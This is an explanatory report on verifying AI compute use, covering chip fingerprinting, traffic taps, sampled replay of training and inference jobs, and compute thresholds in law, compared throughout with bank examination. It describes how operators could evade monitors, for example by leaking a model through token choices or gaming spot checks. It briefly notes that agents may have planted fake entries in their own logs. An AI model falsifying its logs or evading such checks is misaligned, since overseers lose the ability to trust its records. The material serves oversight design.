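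Large runs are easy to catch this way because they use so many chips. Suppose a customer of the invented operator trains a model with twice a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Doing the second half in thirty days would occupy about 3,900 of the operator's 10,000 chips. If each chip takes a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,900 would hold at least one by the end. A chip chosen at random from all 10,000 would then have about a 37% chance of holding evidence, and checking six would give the inspector a 94% chance of finding some.

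Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Nobody has built the system. It needs new firmware, and many chips already sold lack the security features to support it. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and accepted that owners would need a way to exempt some chips.

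The harder problem is a faked training history. A developer could claim, for example, that the fingerprinted weights were only the random numbers from which training starts. Requiring every run to start from numbers generated by a known formula would prevent that. Developers could also have to commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know what the chips will record. But committing to data in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. Other researchers have found ways to fool the 2021 method, and Shavit left a secure replacement as an open problem.

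### Recording everything that crosses the wires

Re-running can confirm the jobs in the customer's records, but a dishonest customer would leave the forbidden job out. Scher and Thiergart suggest addressing this with "compute accounting". The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running some of them. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

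The register would be more trustworthy if the operator did not write it alone. A 2025 survey of verification methods by Baker and colleagues includes a layer of network taps, devices that copy or record what passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a detailed design. A device on every link between a data center and the outside world would fingerprint all traffic in both directions and send only the fingerprints to the examiner. The operator would keep the traffic itself, but if the examiner asked about a fingerprint, the operator would have to send the matching data to a replay facility.

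The device is meant to stop the operator from getting a hidden job's results out, on the theory that a secret model is of little use if it can't leave the building. It would not detect the job directly. An operator could try to hide results in the details of ordinary traffic, such as the numbers that label each connection, so the device replaces those numbers with random ones. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a code.

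Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The device might leak customers' data to the examiner, so a plain glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the examiner receives. To produce the random numbers, each side commits to a number and then reveals it, and the device combines the two.

Even a fingerprint can reveal a short message. AI services often send an answer one token at a time, and a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. An examiner could calculate the fingerprint of every possible packet in advance, then look up the answer. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens or many packets.

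For a center with 100,000 chips serving users at full speed, they estimate that the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a center. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the real figure could be far lower.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. Stock exchanges already use similar taps to record trading, and the team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers. The design does not cover the replay itself, and it assumes that somebody guards the building against hidden radios and people carrying out drives. It focuses mainly on data centers that answer users' requests, not on those that train models.

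### Why the examiner should draw at random

A data center produces too many records to replay them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would detect it with 96% confidence, however much traffic there is. The 96% comes from the formula that bank examiners use, which here gives 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96.

As with loans, if the examiner picks records by judgment and finds no problems, she learns nothing about the records she skipped. An operator that learned she favored the largest customers or the strangest traffic could also hide false records among the rest. A random draw leaves no pattern to exploit, as long as the operator commits to its records before the draw.

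The 96% holds only under two conditions that aren't part of the formula. Every record must be in the pool, so the taps must cover every wire. The operator must also produce every record she draws. Otherwise a cheat could claim to have lost the false ones, so she should treat any missing record as false.

The formula also counts every record equally, which suits millions of short answers to users but not a mixture of large and small jobs. Suppose an operator ran 10,000 jobs in a month, and one of them was a mislabelled training run that used a fifth of all the chip-hours. An examiner who drew 20 jobs at random would have a 0.2% chance of picking it. If she drew 20 chip-hours at random and looked at the jobs they belonged to, her chance would be about 99%. Auditors similarly draw random dollars instead of random invoices, so that large invoices come up more often.

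Finally, as with bad loans, her confidence falls if she fails to recognize some of the false records that she replays.

### Why AI jobs do not repeat exactly

Running the same AI job twice often gives different results, even when the operator is honest. In one experiment, researchers put the same input through a large language model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose its most likely next token.

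The cause is rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it would round off each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers still affects the last few. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other users' requests the chip is handling at the same time. Occasionally the difference changes one token, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

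*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check answers despite this noise. The examiner runs the recorded answer through the model in one pass and checks each token given the recorded text before it, so an early difference doesn't affect the checks on later tokens. This is also three to five times faster than generating the answer.

The method relies on the way many services choose tokens. The model gives each possible token *i* a score *s*_i, and the software adds a random number *g*_i multiplied by the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. It then picks the token with the highest total:

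*z*_i = *s*_i + *T* × *g*_i

An examiner who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers and work out which token should have won. She then subtracts the recorded token's total from the winner's, which gives a gap of zero if they are the same token. If the winner has 7.31 and the recorded token has 7.30, rounding could easily explain the gap, but if the recorded token has 4.80, it almost certainly can't. She then averages the gaps over many tokens.

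In the tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could detect almost perfectly whether an operator had secretly used a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which is longer than most answers, so detecting them would usually require checking a batch of answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested models of up to about 30 billion parameters on two types of chip. The smallest changes to the largest models were hard to detect when the operator and the checker used different chips. One software package, even when run honestly, differed from the others about as much as a mildly compressed model did, and the researchers left it out of their main results. They have not tested speculative decoding, a shortcut in which a small model drafts the text and the large one corrects it.

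False alarms make the 3,200 checks harder to interpret. The researchers measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1% of honest records failed the test, 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms, while misreporting at a rate of 0.1% would add only about three failures from misreported records. The examiner would need a stricter second test for the records that failed.

One candidate is a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which Karvonen and colleagues also built. It revealed 4-bit compression after only two tokens, but the operator has to save it while the job runs. It also doesn't establish that the model generated the text, because an operator could write any text, run it through the right model, and record a genuine fingerprint.

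Tolerance for rounding errors also lets a dishonest operator hide information in the output. Where two tokens are nearly tied, the operator could choose between them to encode a secret message and attribute the choices to rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 0.1 bits per token even when the examiner replays with the correct seed. In their model, a freely chosen token carries about 17 bits, so the leak is equivalent to making up about 0.6% of all tokens. That is six times the rate of misreporting that the 3,200 checks are meant to detect. At full speed, the invented operator could leak a one-terabyte model this way in about 46 days.

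The best remedy is to remove the noise. Researchers have already made answers repeat exactly when the chips, the software and the grouping of requests are the same. Cankaya and colleagues report that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this for one of its leading models, apparently with little loss of speed. If operators adopted such software and logged how they grouped requests, an examiner could demand identical results.

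### AFTUNE, a working version

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) built and tested a replay system called AFTUNE. It lets a customer check both fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on the customer's data, and the answers the model gives afterwards. The customer pays for the training but isn't allowed to see the model, so the provider could skip half of the work and still charge for all of it.

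AFTUNE divides the job into blocks, each covering a few neighboring layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends fingerprints of them to the customer. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a processor with protected memory on the provider's premises re-runs them and reports whether the results match. Because each block is small, the processor needs only 16 gigabytes of protected memory.

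All the fingerprints come from the provider, the party under suspicion. They are still useful because one block's output is the next block's input, so a false entry has to match the entries next to it, much as in double-entry bookkeeping. The chain ends in the customer's own data and a fingerprint of the original model that the provider published before the contract, neither of which the provider can quietly change.

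Recording slowed the fine-tuning of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 11% to 36%, and slowed answers by 4% to 15%. Larger blocks add less overhead but take longer to check. Checking one block of the 8-billion-parameter model took between 21 and 76 seconds.

How well the sampling works depends on how much of the job the cheating touches. Jin and colleagues calculated these chances for that model:

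| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 87.3% |
| Tampers with 10% of the training examples | 20% of blocks, at random | 35.9% |
| Tampers with 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters, at random | 97.8% |
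| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% of blocks, at random | 50.0% |

A customer who fears tampered data does much better by sampling only from the blocks where data enters. Judgment is useful for choosing this pool, as long as the blocks are still drawn from it at random. The last row is less encouraging, because a single change within one block is as likely to go undetected as that block is to be left out of the sample.

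AFTUNE is far from ready for a leading model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a mid-range setup stored 146 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need about 71 terabytes. Jin and colleagues also found that the 16-bit numbers in which models usually run are too imprecise for checking answers, because a provider could hide harmful changes within the rounding errors. They recommend 32-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory. AFTUNE is also vulnerable to the hardware attacks that threaten attestation, because the provider has physical access to the protected processor.

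### A place both sides trust

Replaying an hour of training starts from a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the model. A developer will not hand that to an inspector without strong guarantees. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, where both sides would approve the equipment and only the verdict would leave. Scher and Thiergart, writing about rival governments that would suspect each other of tampering with the chips, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

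A national examiner's task is easier because the law can require her staff to keep secrets, as it does with bank examiners. But a government facility that received parts of every leading model would attract thieves. Replaying small blocks would expose less, because no single block contains the whole model.

She might instead re-run jobs at the operator's own data center, on machines she picks at random and disconnects from the network. Using the same machines would reduce the rounding differences, but the operator already knows the expected answers. A rigged machine could look up an answer in the records and return it without calculating anything, so she would have to supply or verify the software herself.

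### What a matching replay proves

A loan file helps an examiner judge whether the borrower will repay, but a matching replay shows only that the customer's record is true. If a customer accurately records that it trained a model to find flaws in banking software, the replay will match, however dangerous the model is.

Following Baker's survey, Cankaya and colleagues distinguish four problems: whether the declared work is accurate, whether it is allowed, whether the same machines did anything undeclared, and whether the operator has hidden machines. Replay addresses the first. The taps help with undeclared work, but only if its results leave through the wires, and counting the machines is the best check for hidden ones.

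Still, a replay puts an authentic copy of the job where someone can test it. Shavit would use the trusted cluster to measure the finished model's abilities or to search the training data for forbidden material, such as code for breaking into computers. From the results, the examiner would make the kind of judgment a bank examiner makes from a loan file, but with less to go on. A bank examiner can use agreed grades and decades of data on defaults, whereas Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating AI models is still in its early stages.

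In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not rule out that agents had planted convincing fakes in their own logs. Re-running the model on the recorded inputs would probably have exposed any text added to a log afterwards as though the model had written it. For that, OpenAI would have had to save everything the agents received, including replies from outside websites, because a website cannot be made to behave exactly as it did in July. Even if the replay had matched perfectly, investigators would still have had to work out from the transcripts that an attack was under way.

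### Whose permission the examiner needs

A US bank's borrowers cannot block an examination. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts the federal government's access to customers' bank records, but it exempts bank supervisors doing their normal work. No comparable law covers the records of a compute operator's customers.

A laboratory that trains on its own machines can give the examiner permission to use its code and models. When a customer rents the machines, the examiner needs the customer's records and keys. The simplest solution is to make replay, alongside attestation reports, a condition of renting large amounts of computing power, and to write that duty into the contract and the law. In a fine-tuning job, the customer owns the data and the provider owns the model. AFTUNE suits that case because the protected processor keeps the model secret from the customer and returns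 only the result of the check.

It is harder to get consent from the people whose information is in the data. Records of an AI service include its users' messages, and a hospital's records may include patients' notes. European data protection law allows a company to hand over personal data without consent if another law requires it, so a replay law could remove the need for consent. But the company would also have to store the messages for months in case the examiner picked them for the sample, and some AI companies promise business customers not to keep their messages at all. Legislators would have to override such promises or accept that those customers' records can't be replayed.

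Training runs raise the problem less often, because their data doesn't usually come from users in real time. For AI services, an examiner who has a copy of the model can avoid the problem by posing as a customer and sending her own prompts. If she sets the temperature to zero, she doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could defeat such spot checks by running the proper model for requests with that setting and a cheaper one for all others.

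## Why there is no capital ratio for compute

Suppose the examiner of the invented operator has found all 10,000 accelerators, the customer files are in order, and every stretch of work she re-ran matched its record. A bank examiner with records this reliable could calculate the capital ratio and compare it with the legal minimum, but there is no agreed way to turn the compute operator's records into a single number.

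To calculate a meaningful capital ratio, bank supervisors need a common unit for different risks, evidence of past losses to set the risk weights, and risks they can add together. They also rely on the bank taking losses first and holding enough capital to absorb them. Compute operators meet hardly any of these conditions, and even banks do not fully meet all of them.

### What a ratio would need

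Operators have common units for work, the chip-hour and the FLOP, but neither measures harm. Dollars could measure it, up to a point. US agencies routinely value a life saved at more than $10 million when they weigh a regulation's costs and benefits, so an official could put a dollar value on a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. To calculate the risk from a particular customer's job, the official would also need to know the chance that it leads to such an attack, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

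Banks can estimate the chance that a small company will default because small companies default often. Dangerous AI models have so far been too rare for regulators to estimate their risk the same way. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that developers will have trained 165 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if all 165 turned out to be harmless, regulators using the bank examiners' sampling formula could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous models is at most 1.8%, or about one in 55. This conclusion also assumes that the next model will resemble the previous 165, but developers build new models to do things that the old ones could not.

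A regulator could pick weights by judgment instead. Bank regulators began that way in 1988, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, agreed on a handful of weights between 0% and 100%. For the invented compute operator, a month's weights might look like this:

| Work | Chip-hours | Invented weight | Weighted chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle or under repair | 0.7m | 0% | 0 |
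| Scientific models, including the drug company's | 1.5m | 20% | 0.3m |
| Answering users' requests | 4.0m | 50% | 2.0m |
| Training general-purpose language models | 1.0m | 100% | 1.0m |
| Total | 7.2m | | 3.3m |

If the regulator gave answering requests a weight of 20%, the same as scientific work, the total would fall by more than a third, to 2.1 million. No evidence exists to settle which weight is right. Bank regulators also argue about weights, but they can look up how many mortgages and business loans went bad. A customer could also lower the total by describing a language model as scientific work, and the examiner often could not tell without the customer's cooperation.

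Adding up risks is imperfect even at banks, because borrowers fail together in a recession. The international formula for large banks allows for this by assuming that all borrowers depend on the same economy and that no single loan is very large. With compute, adding can overstate or understate the danger. A hundred customers who each use 10^23 FLOP to adapt small models add up to 10^25 FLOP, but none of them has a model trained at close to that scale. Fifty shell companies that secretly share one training run each look harmless when assessed separately. The danger may also continue after the chip-hours are used, since a customer can train a model at one operator and run it at another.

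A bank's owners lose their money before its depositors do, whereas misuse of computing power mostly hurts outsiders. But a large bank's failure also hurts people who never dealt with it, so the Basel Committee scores the biggest banks on size, links to other banks, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital worth 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Each category counts for a fifth of the score, by convention rather than measurement. A regulator could score compute operators in a similar way, but it would have to decide what a high-scoring operator should hold more of.

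A law could require compute operators to carry insurance, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for US nuclear plants. Plants must buy private cover, now about $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that cover. Such a law would make compute operators bear part of the cost of any harm and give insurers a reason to inspect them. But bank capital prevents the harm, because depositors get their money back, while insurance would only compensate victims afterwards and could not retrieve a copied model.

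### Computation as a stand-in for risk

Lawmakers have so far relied on a simpler figure, the total computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended limits based on training compute. Developers can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and operators can check it without seeing the developer's code. A developer using a given method can't reduce its compute without making its model weaker, but it could adjust its score on a particular test. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million, so most small companies and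 universities fall below a threshold.

Computation does not measure risk well. More computation tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. None of these links is perfect, and the weaknesses compound. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected computation with danger, the correlation between computation and danger would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk, which also depends on who wants to do harm and how well others can defend themselves.

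They concluded that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. A model that crosses it would trigger notification and closer study, and the safeguards the developer needs would depend on test results. Similarly, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses, whether or not anyone has shown that it is harmful.

Used this way, a compute threshold resembles the $6 billion asset limit for less frequent bank examinations. A bank with $6.1 billion is hardly riskier than one with $5.9 billion, but the limit is easy to check and helps examiners decide where to spend their time. A capital ratio has to do more, because a bank that falls below the minimum must change its behavior.

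Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubted that computation could serve even as a filter. None of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Hooker argued that researchers have predicted poorly which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Scale does worsen some problems, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorized data, but these effects appear far below either threshold.

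Hooker's other main evidence is that small models increasingly beat big ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B did the same to BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples are weaker than they look because the laws count operations, not parameters. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion, which gives about 4 × 10^24. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's computation, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. BLOOM was trained on so little text that it used only about half as much computation as Llama 3 8B. The Falcon comparison still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

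Hooker also objected that the laws define FLOP too loosely, which lets developers choose whichever way of counting suits them. They can count either the operations that the training method requires or all those that the chips carry out, including wasted ones. Kimpson and colleagues count all executed operations in their power measurements, because each one uses energy. The rules also differ on number formats, since Biden's order counted "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU's text mentions only floating-point operations.

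Hooker would replace the fixed figure with one that adjusts each year to catch a set percentage of new models, and would combine computation with other measures in a risk index. The adjusted figure would not go out of date, but it would flag the same share of models whether all of that year's models were harmless or most were dangerous. An index would need weights, and there is as little evidence for choosing them as there is for weighting chip-hours.

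Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the laws use thresholds for. Her objections are most convincing against using computation to decide which safeguards a model needs, a use Heim and Koessler also oppose, and less convincing against a duty to register. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registering a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork, and that computation or cost may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

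### What the count leaves out

A filter can raise false alarms and still be useful, but not if it misses many dangerous models. Developers have found more ways to improve a model without adding to its main training run. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training computation, but they advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The preamble to the AI Act suggests also counting computation used to improve a model before release. Developers have since used far more computation for reinforcement learning after the main run, which strengthens the case for the broader count.

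Developers can also use more computation on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this might let a model trained below a threshold match models above it. The paper reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing scores still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in computation. But a developer who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it until researchers learned how to use it.

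Lawmakers could not fix this just by adding inference to the total, because a popular service uses enormous amounts of computation on harmless questions. If the invented operator's 10,000 chips did nothing but answer users, at a realistic 40% of their maximum speed, they would use more than 10^25 FLOP every month. The danger depends on how much computation a user can concentrate on one problem, so a limit would have to account for both how the developer trained the model and how people use it.

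*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, among the ways to get similar abilities from much less computation and so stay under the threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect that the size of a training run will stop being a good enough proxy for danger, because better methods will make small runs more powerful and because a large run might be safe if its developer could make a strong case for it.

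### The thresholds in law

The EU threshold is still 10^25 after the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, which partly answers the objection about small models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

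The article requires the Commission to change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. In a study for the EU, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold in April 2026 and that the Commission still had not committed to an update.

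It is hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms make it possible to build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also noted that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it.

The US federal duty to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP ended in January 2025, when Biden's order was revoked. The same threshold appeared in the worldwide chip-export rule that the Commerce Department declined to enforce, and California put it into a state law on advanced models in September 2025. Regulators who keep using it will have more models to oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number added each year still rising.

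### Two customers with the same bill

Suppose another customer rents 2,048 H200s for 90 days, as the drug company does for its protein model, but trains an openly available language model to break into banks' computers. Each rental comes to 4.4 million chip-hours, so a ratio based only on computation would rate the two customers as equally risky.

Risk weights would separate the two customers only if the examiner knew what each was doing, and then she could judge the jobs directly. The drug company may not be harmless either, since a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. The AI Act in effect gives such a model a weight of zero, because the 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, though a specialist in biology might give it a higher one.

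A smaller customer that only fine-tunes a model might be more dangerous than either, but an examiner who ranked customers by computation would rank it low. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, which 2,048 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could finish in about a day and a half.

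### Counting the hours that the records do not explain

The examiner could calculate a narrower figure with more confidence, the share of an operator's chip-hours that its records do not explain. Total chip-hours are hard to falsify once she has counted the machines, because each accelerator has 720 hours in a thirty-day month whether or not anyone uses it. Under Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, an operator would have to keep the unexplained share small.

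Consider a larger invented operator with 50,000 accelerators. In thirty days they provide 50,000 × 720, or 36 million chip-hours. If the records leave 5% unexplained, that is 1.8 million chip-hours. To turn this into computation, the examiner needs a speed, and a plausible one for training on chips like the H100 is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

1.8 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

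At that rate, someone using only the unexplained hours would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about four months and 10^26 in a little over three years. If the hidden job ran at the chips' maximum speed, which no real training run does, it would reach 10^25 in about six weeks.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. The operator's month might break down as follows:

| Evidence for the hours | Chip-hours |
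|---|---|
| Records that the examiner sampled by re-running | 21.0m |
| Signed software fingerprints, but no re-running | 7.0m |
| Invoice and the customer's own description only | 4.0m |
| Idle, confirmed by power readings | 2.2m |
| No usable record | 1.8m |

If she accepts everything except the last row, 5% is unexplained. This rises to 16% if she rejects descriptions that only the customer supports, and to 36% if she also rejects fingerprints because the same software can do many jobs. That 36% is enough for 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. Re-running also leaves some doubt, because a sample of 59 matching records would rule out only an error rate above 5% among the records it was drawn from. For 21 million chip-hours, that could leave about another million chip-hours in doubt.

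Some unexplained time has innocent causes, because large clusters break down often and staff may not record every restart. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, although useful training time stayed above 90%. An examiner would expect a log of each failure and a drop in power use at the same time, but should not treat a gap of a few percent as proof of cheating.

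She should also look at how the unexplained hours are spread. The 1.8 million hours could come from 2,500 accelerators missing from the records all month, or from all 50,000 missing for 72 minutes a day. The 2,500 chips would suit a hidden training run, and she could find them by listing the serial numbers that never appear. Short gaps are more likely to come from sloppy logging, unless they occur at the same time on thousands of linked chips.

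A fixed percentage would also be a poor legal limit, because an allowance that is safe for a small operator gives a large one too much room. The table shows how large an unexplained share would permit 10^25 FLOP over twelve thirty-day months, at the same useful speed:

| Accelerators | Unexplained share that permits 10^25 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0% |
| 50,000 | 1.6% |
| 200,000 | 0.4% |
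| 1,000,000 | 0.08% |

Capital ratios work for banks of different sizes because, at the same ratio, a bank with ten times the assets has ten times the capital. A hidden training run is no less dangerous at a larger operator. A regulator would therefore do better to limit the number of unexplained chip-hours, not their share of the total, and to look more closely at small operators that might be working together.

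The share of compute hours that an operator can't explain measures how far the examiner can trust its records, not how dangerous its workloads are. An operator with no unexplained hours might be hosting a fully documented model for attacking power grids. Another might have a gap of 10% because of bad logging software.

### The lesson from banks' operational risk

Banks face a similar risk that their procedures or records will fail. They call it operational risk, the risk of loss from bad procedures, staff errors or misconduct, broken systems, and outside events such as fraud. From 2004, international standards let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against this risk. Each bank that did so had to estimate the annual loss it should expect to exceed only once in a thousand years. It based the estimate on its own past losses, those of other banks, imagined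 scenarios and its assessment of its own controls.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the operational risk models, and in December 2017 it confirmed the decision. It had found the models too complex, and banks built them so differently that nobody could compare the results, which undermined confidence in capital ratios generally. The financial crisis had also shown that some banks held too little capital for their operational losses. Many of these losses came from misconduct, which models fitted to past years predict poorly. In August 2014, for example, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle claims about mortgage securities, many of them sold by companies it later bought.

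The replacement is a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and expenses. The bank combines these into a "business indicator" and multiplies the first €1 billion by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion starts with a charge *B* of €270 million. The formula then multiplies this by

ln(*e* − 1 + (*L*/*B*)^0.8)

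where *e* is about 2.718 and *L* is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If *L* equals *B*, the multiplier is 1. If the bank has lost €36 million a year, *L* is €540 million, twice *B*, and the multiplier rises to about 1.24, which makes the charge about €335 million. National regulators may leave out the multiplier, and the EU has done so.

Without the multiplier, two banks with the same income need the same capital for operational risk, even if one has far better controls. Regulators accepted this crude measure of size because every bank calculates it the same way, which is also the main argument for a FLOP threshold. By the same reasoning, regulators rather than operators should probably define which chip-hours count as explained. An operator using its own definition could report 5% of its chip-hours as unexplained when a stricter definition would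 give 36%.

Even a crude capital charge for operational risk is based on losses that banks eventually record in money. An undeclared training run might never cost the operator anything, so a regulator could not check after ten years whether a 5% allowance had been too generous.

### The operator's own debts

Examiners could use most of their ordinary methods to judge whether an operator will go bankrupt. Lenders have made large loans against AI chips since at least 2023, when CoreWeave, a US company that rents out Nvidia accelerators, borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as security. According to the prospectus for its March 2025 share sale, CoreWeave owed about $8 billion at the end of 2024 and had earned 62% of that year's revenue from Microsoft. A bank examiner would quickly notice this dependence on one customer. US national banks may generally lend no more than 15% of their capital to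 a single borrower without good collateral, but no similar limit applies to an operator's dependence on one customer.

The value of the chips is the hardest item to judge. Suppose the smaller invented operator paid $240 million for its 6,000 accelerators, including servers and network, and borrowed $180 million of that, which it repays in four equal yearly installments. After a year it owes $135 million. If it spreads the cost of the chips over six years, they are worth $200 million on its books, $65 million more than the loan. But if newer chips have cut their resale price to half of what the operator paid, they would sell for $120 million, and the lender would be $15 million short.

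An examiner can read the loan agreement, ask dealers what used H200s sell for, and add up the rent that customers have promised. She should also count the payments on the 4,000 leased accelerators, which the operator owes even when the machines are idle. If the rent covers the loan and lease payments, the fall in resale value may not matter, much as a bank can hold a bond that has lost market value until the borrower repays it. But this can fail if the operator runs out of cash first, as Silicon Valley Bank found when withdrawals led it to sell bonds at a loss.

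Such an examination would help predict an outage but would not reveal dangerous work. At $2 per chip-hour, the drug company and the customer training a model to break into banks each pay about $8.8 million. A lender would welcome either contract, and an operator that refused the second customer would have less money to repay its loan.

An operator short of cash has more reason than others to accept such a customer without asking many questions. An examiner could therefore use operators' debts and payment dates to decide whose customer files to read first, but she would still need to read the files of operators with healthy balance sheets.
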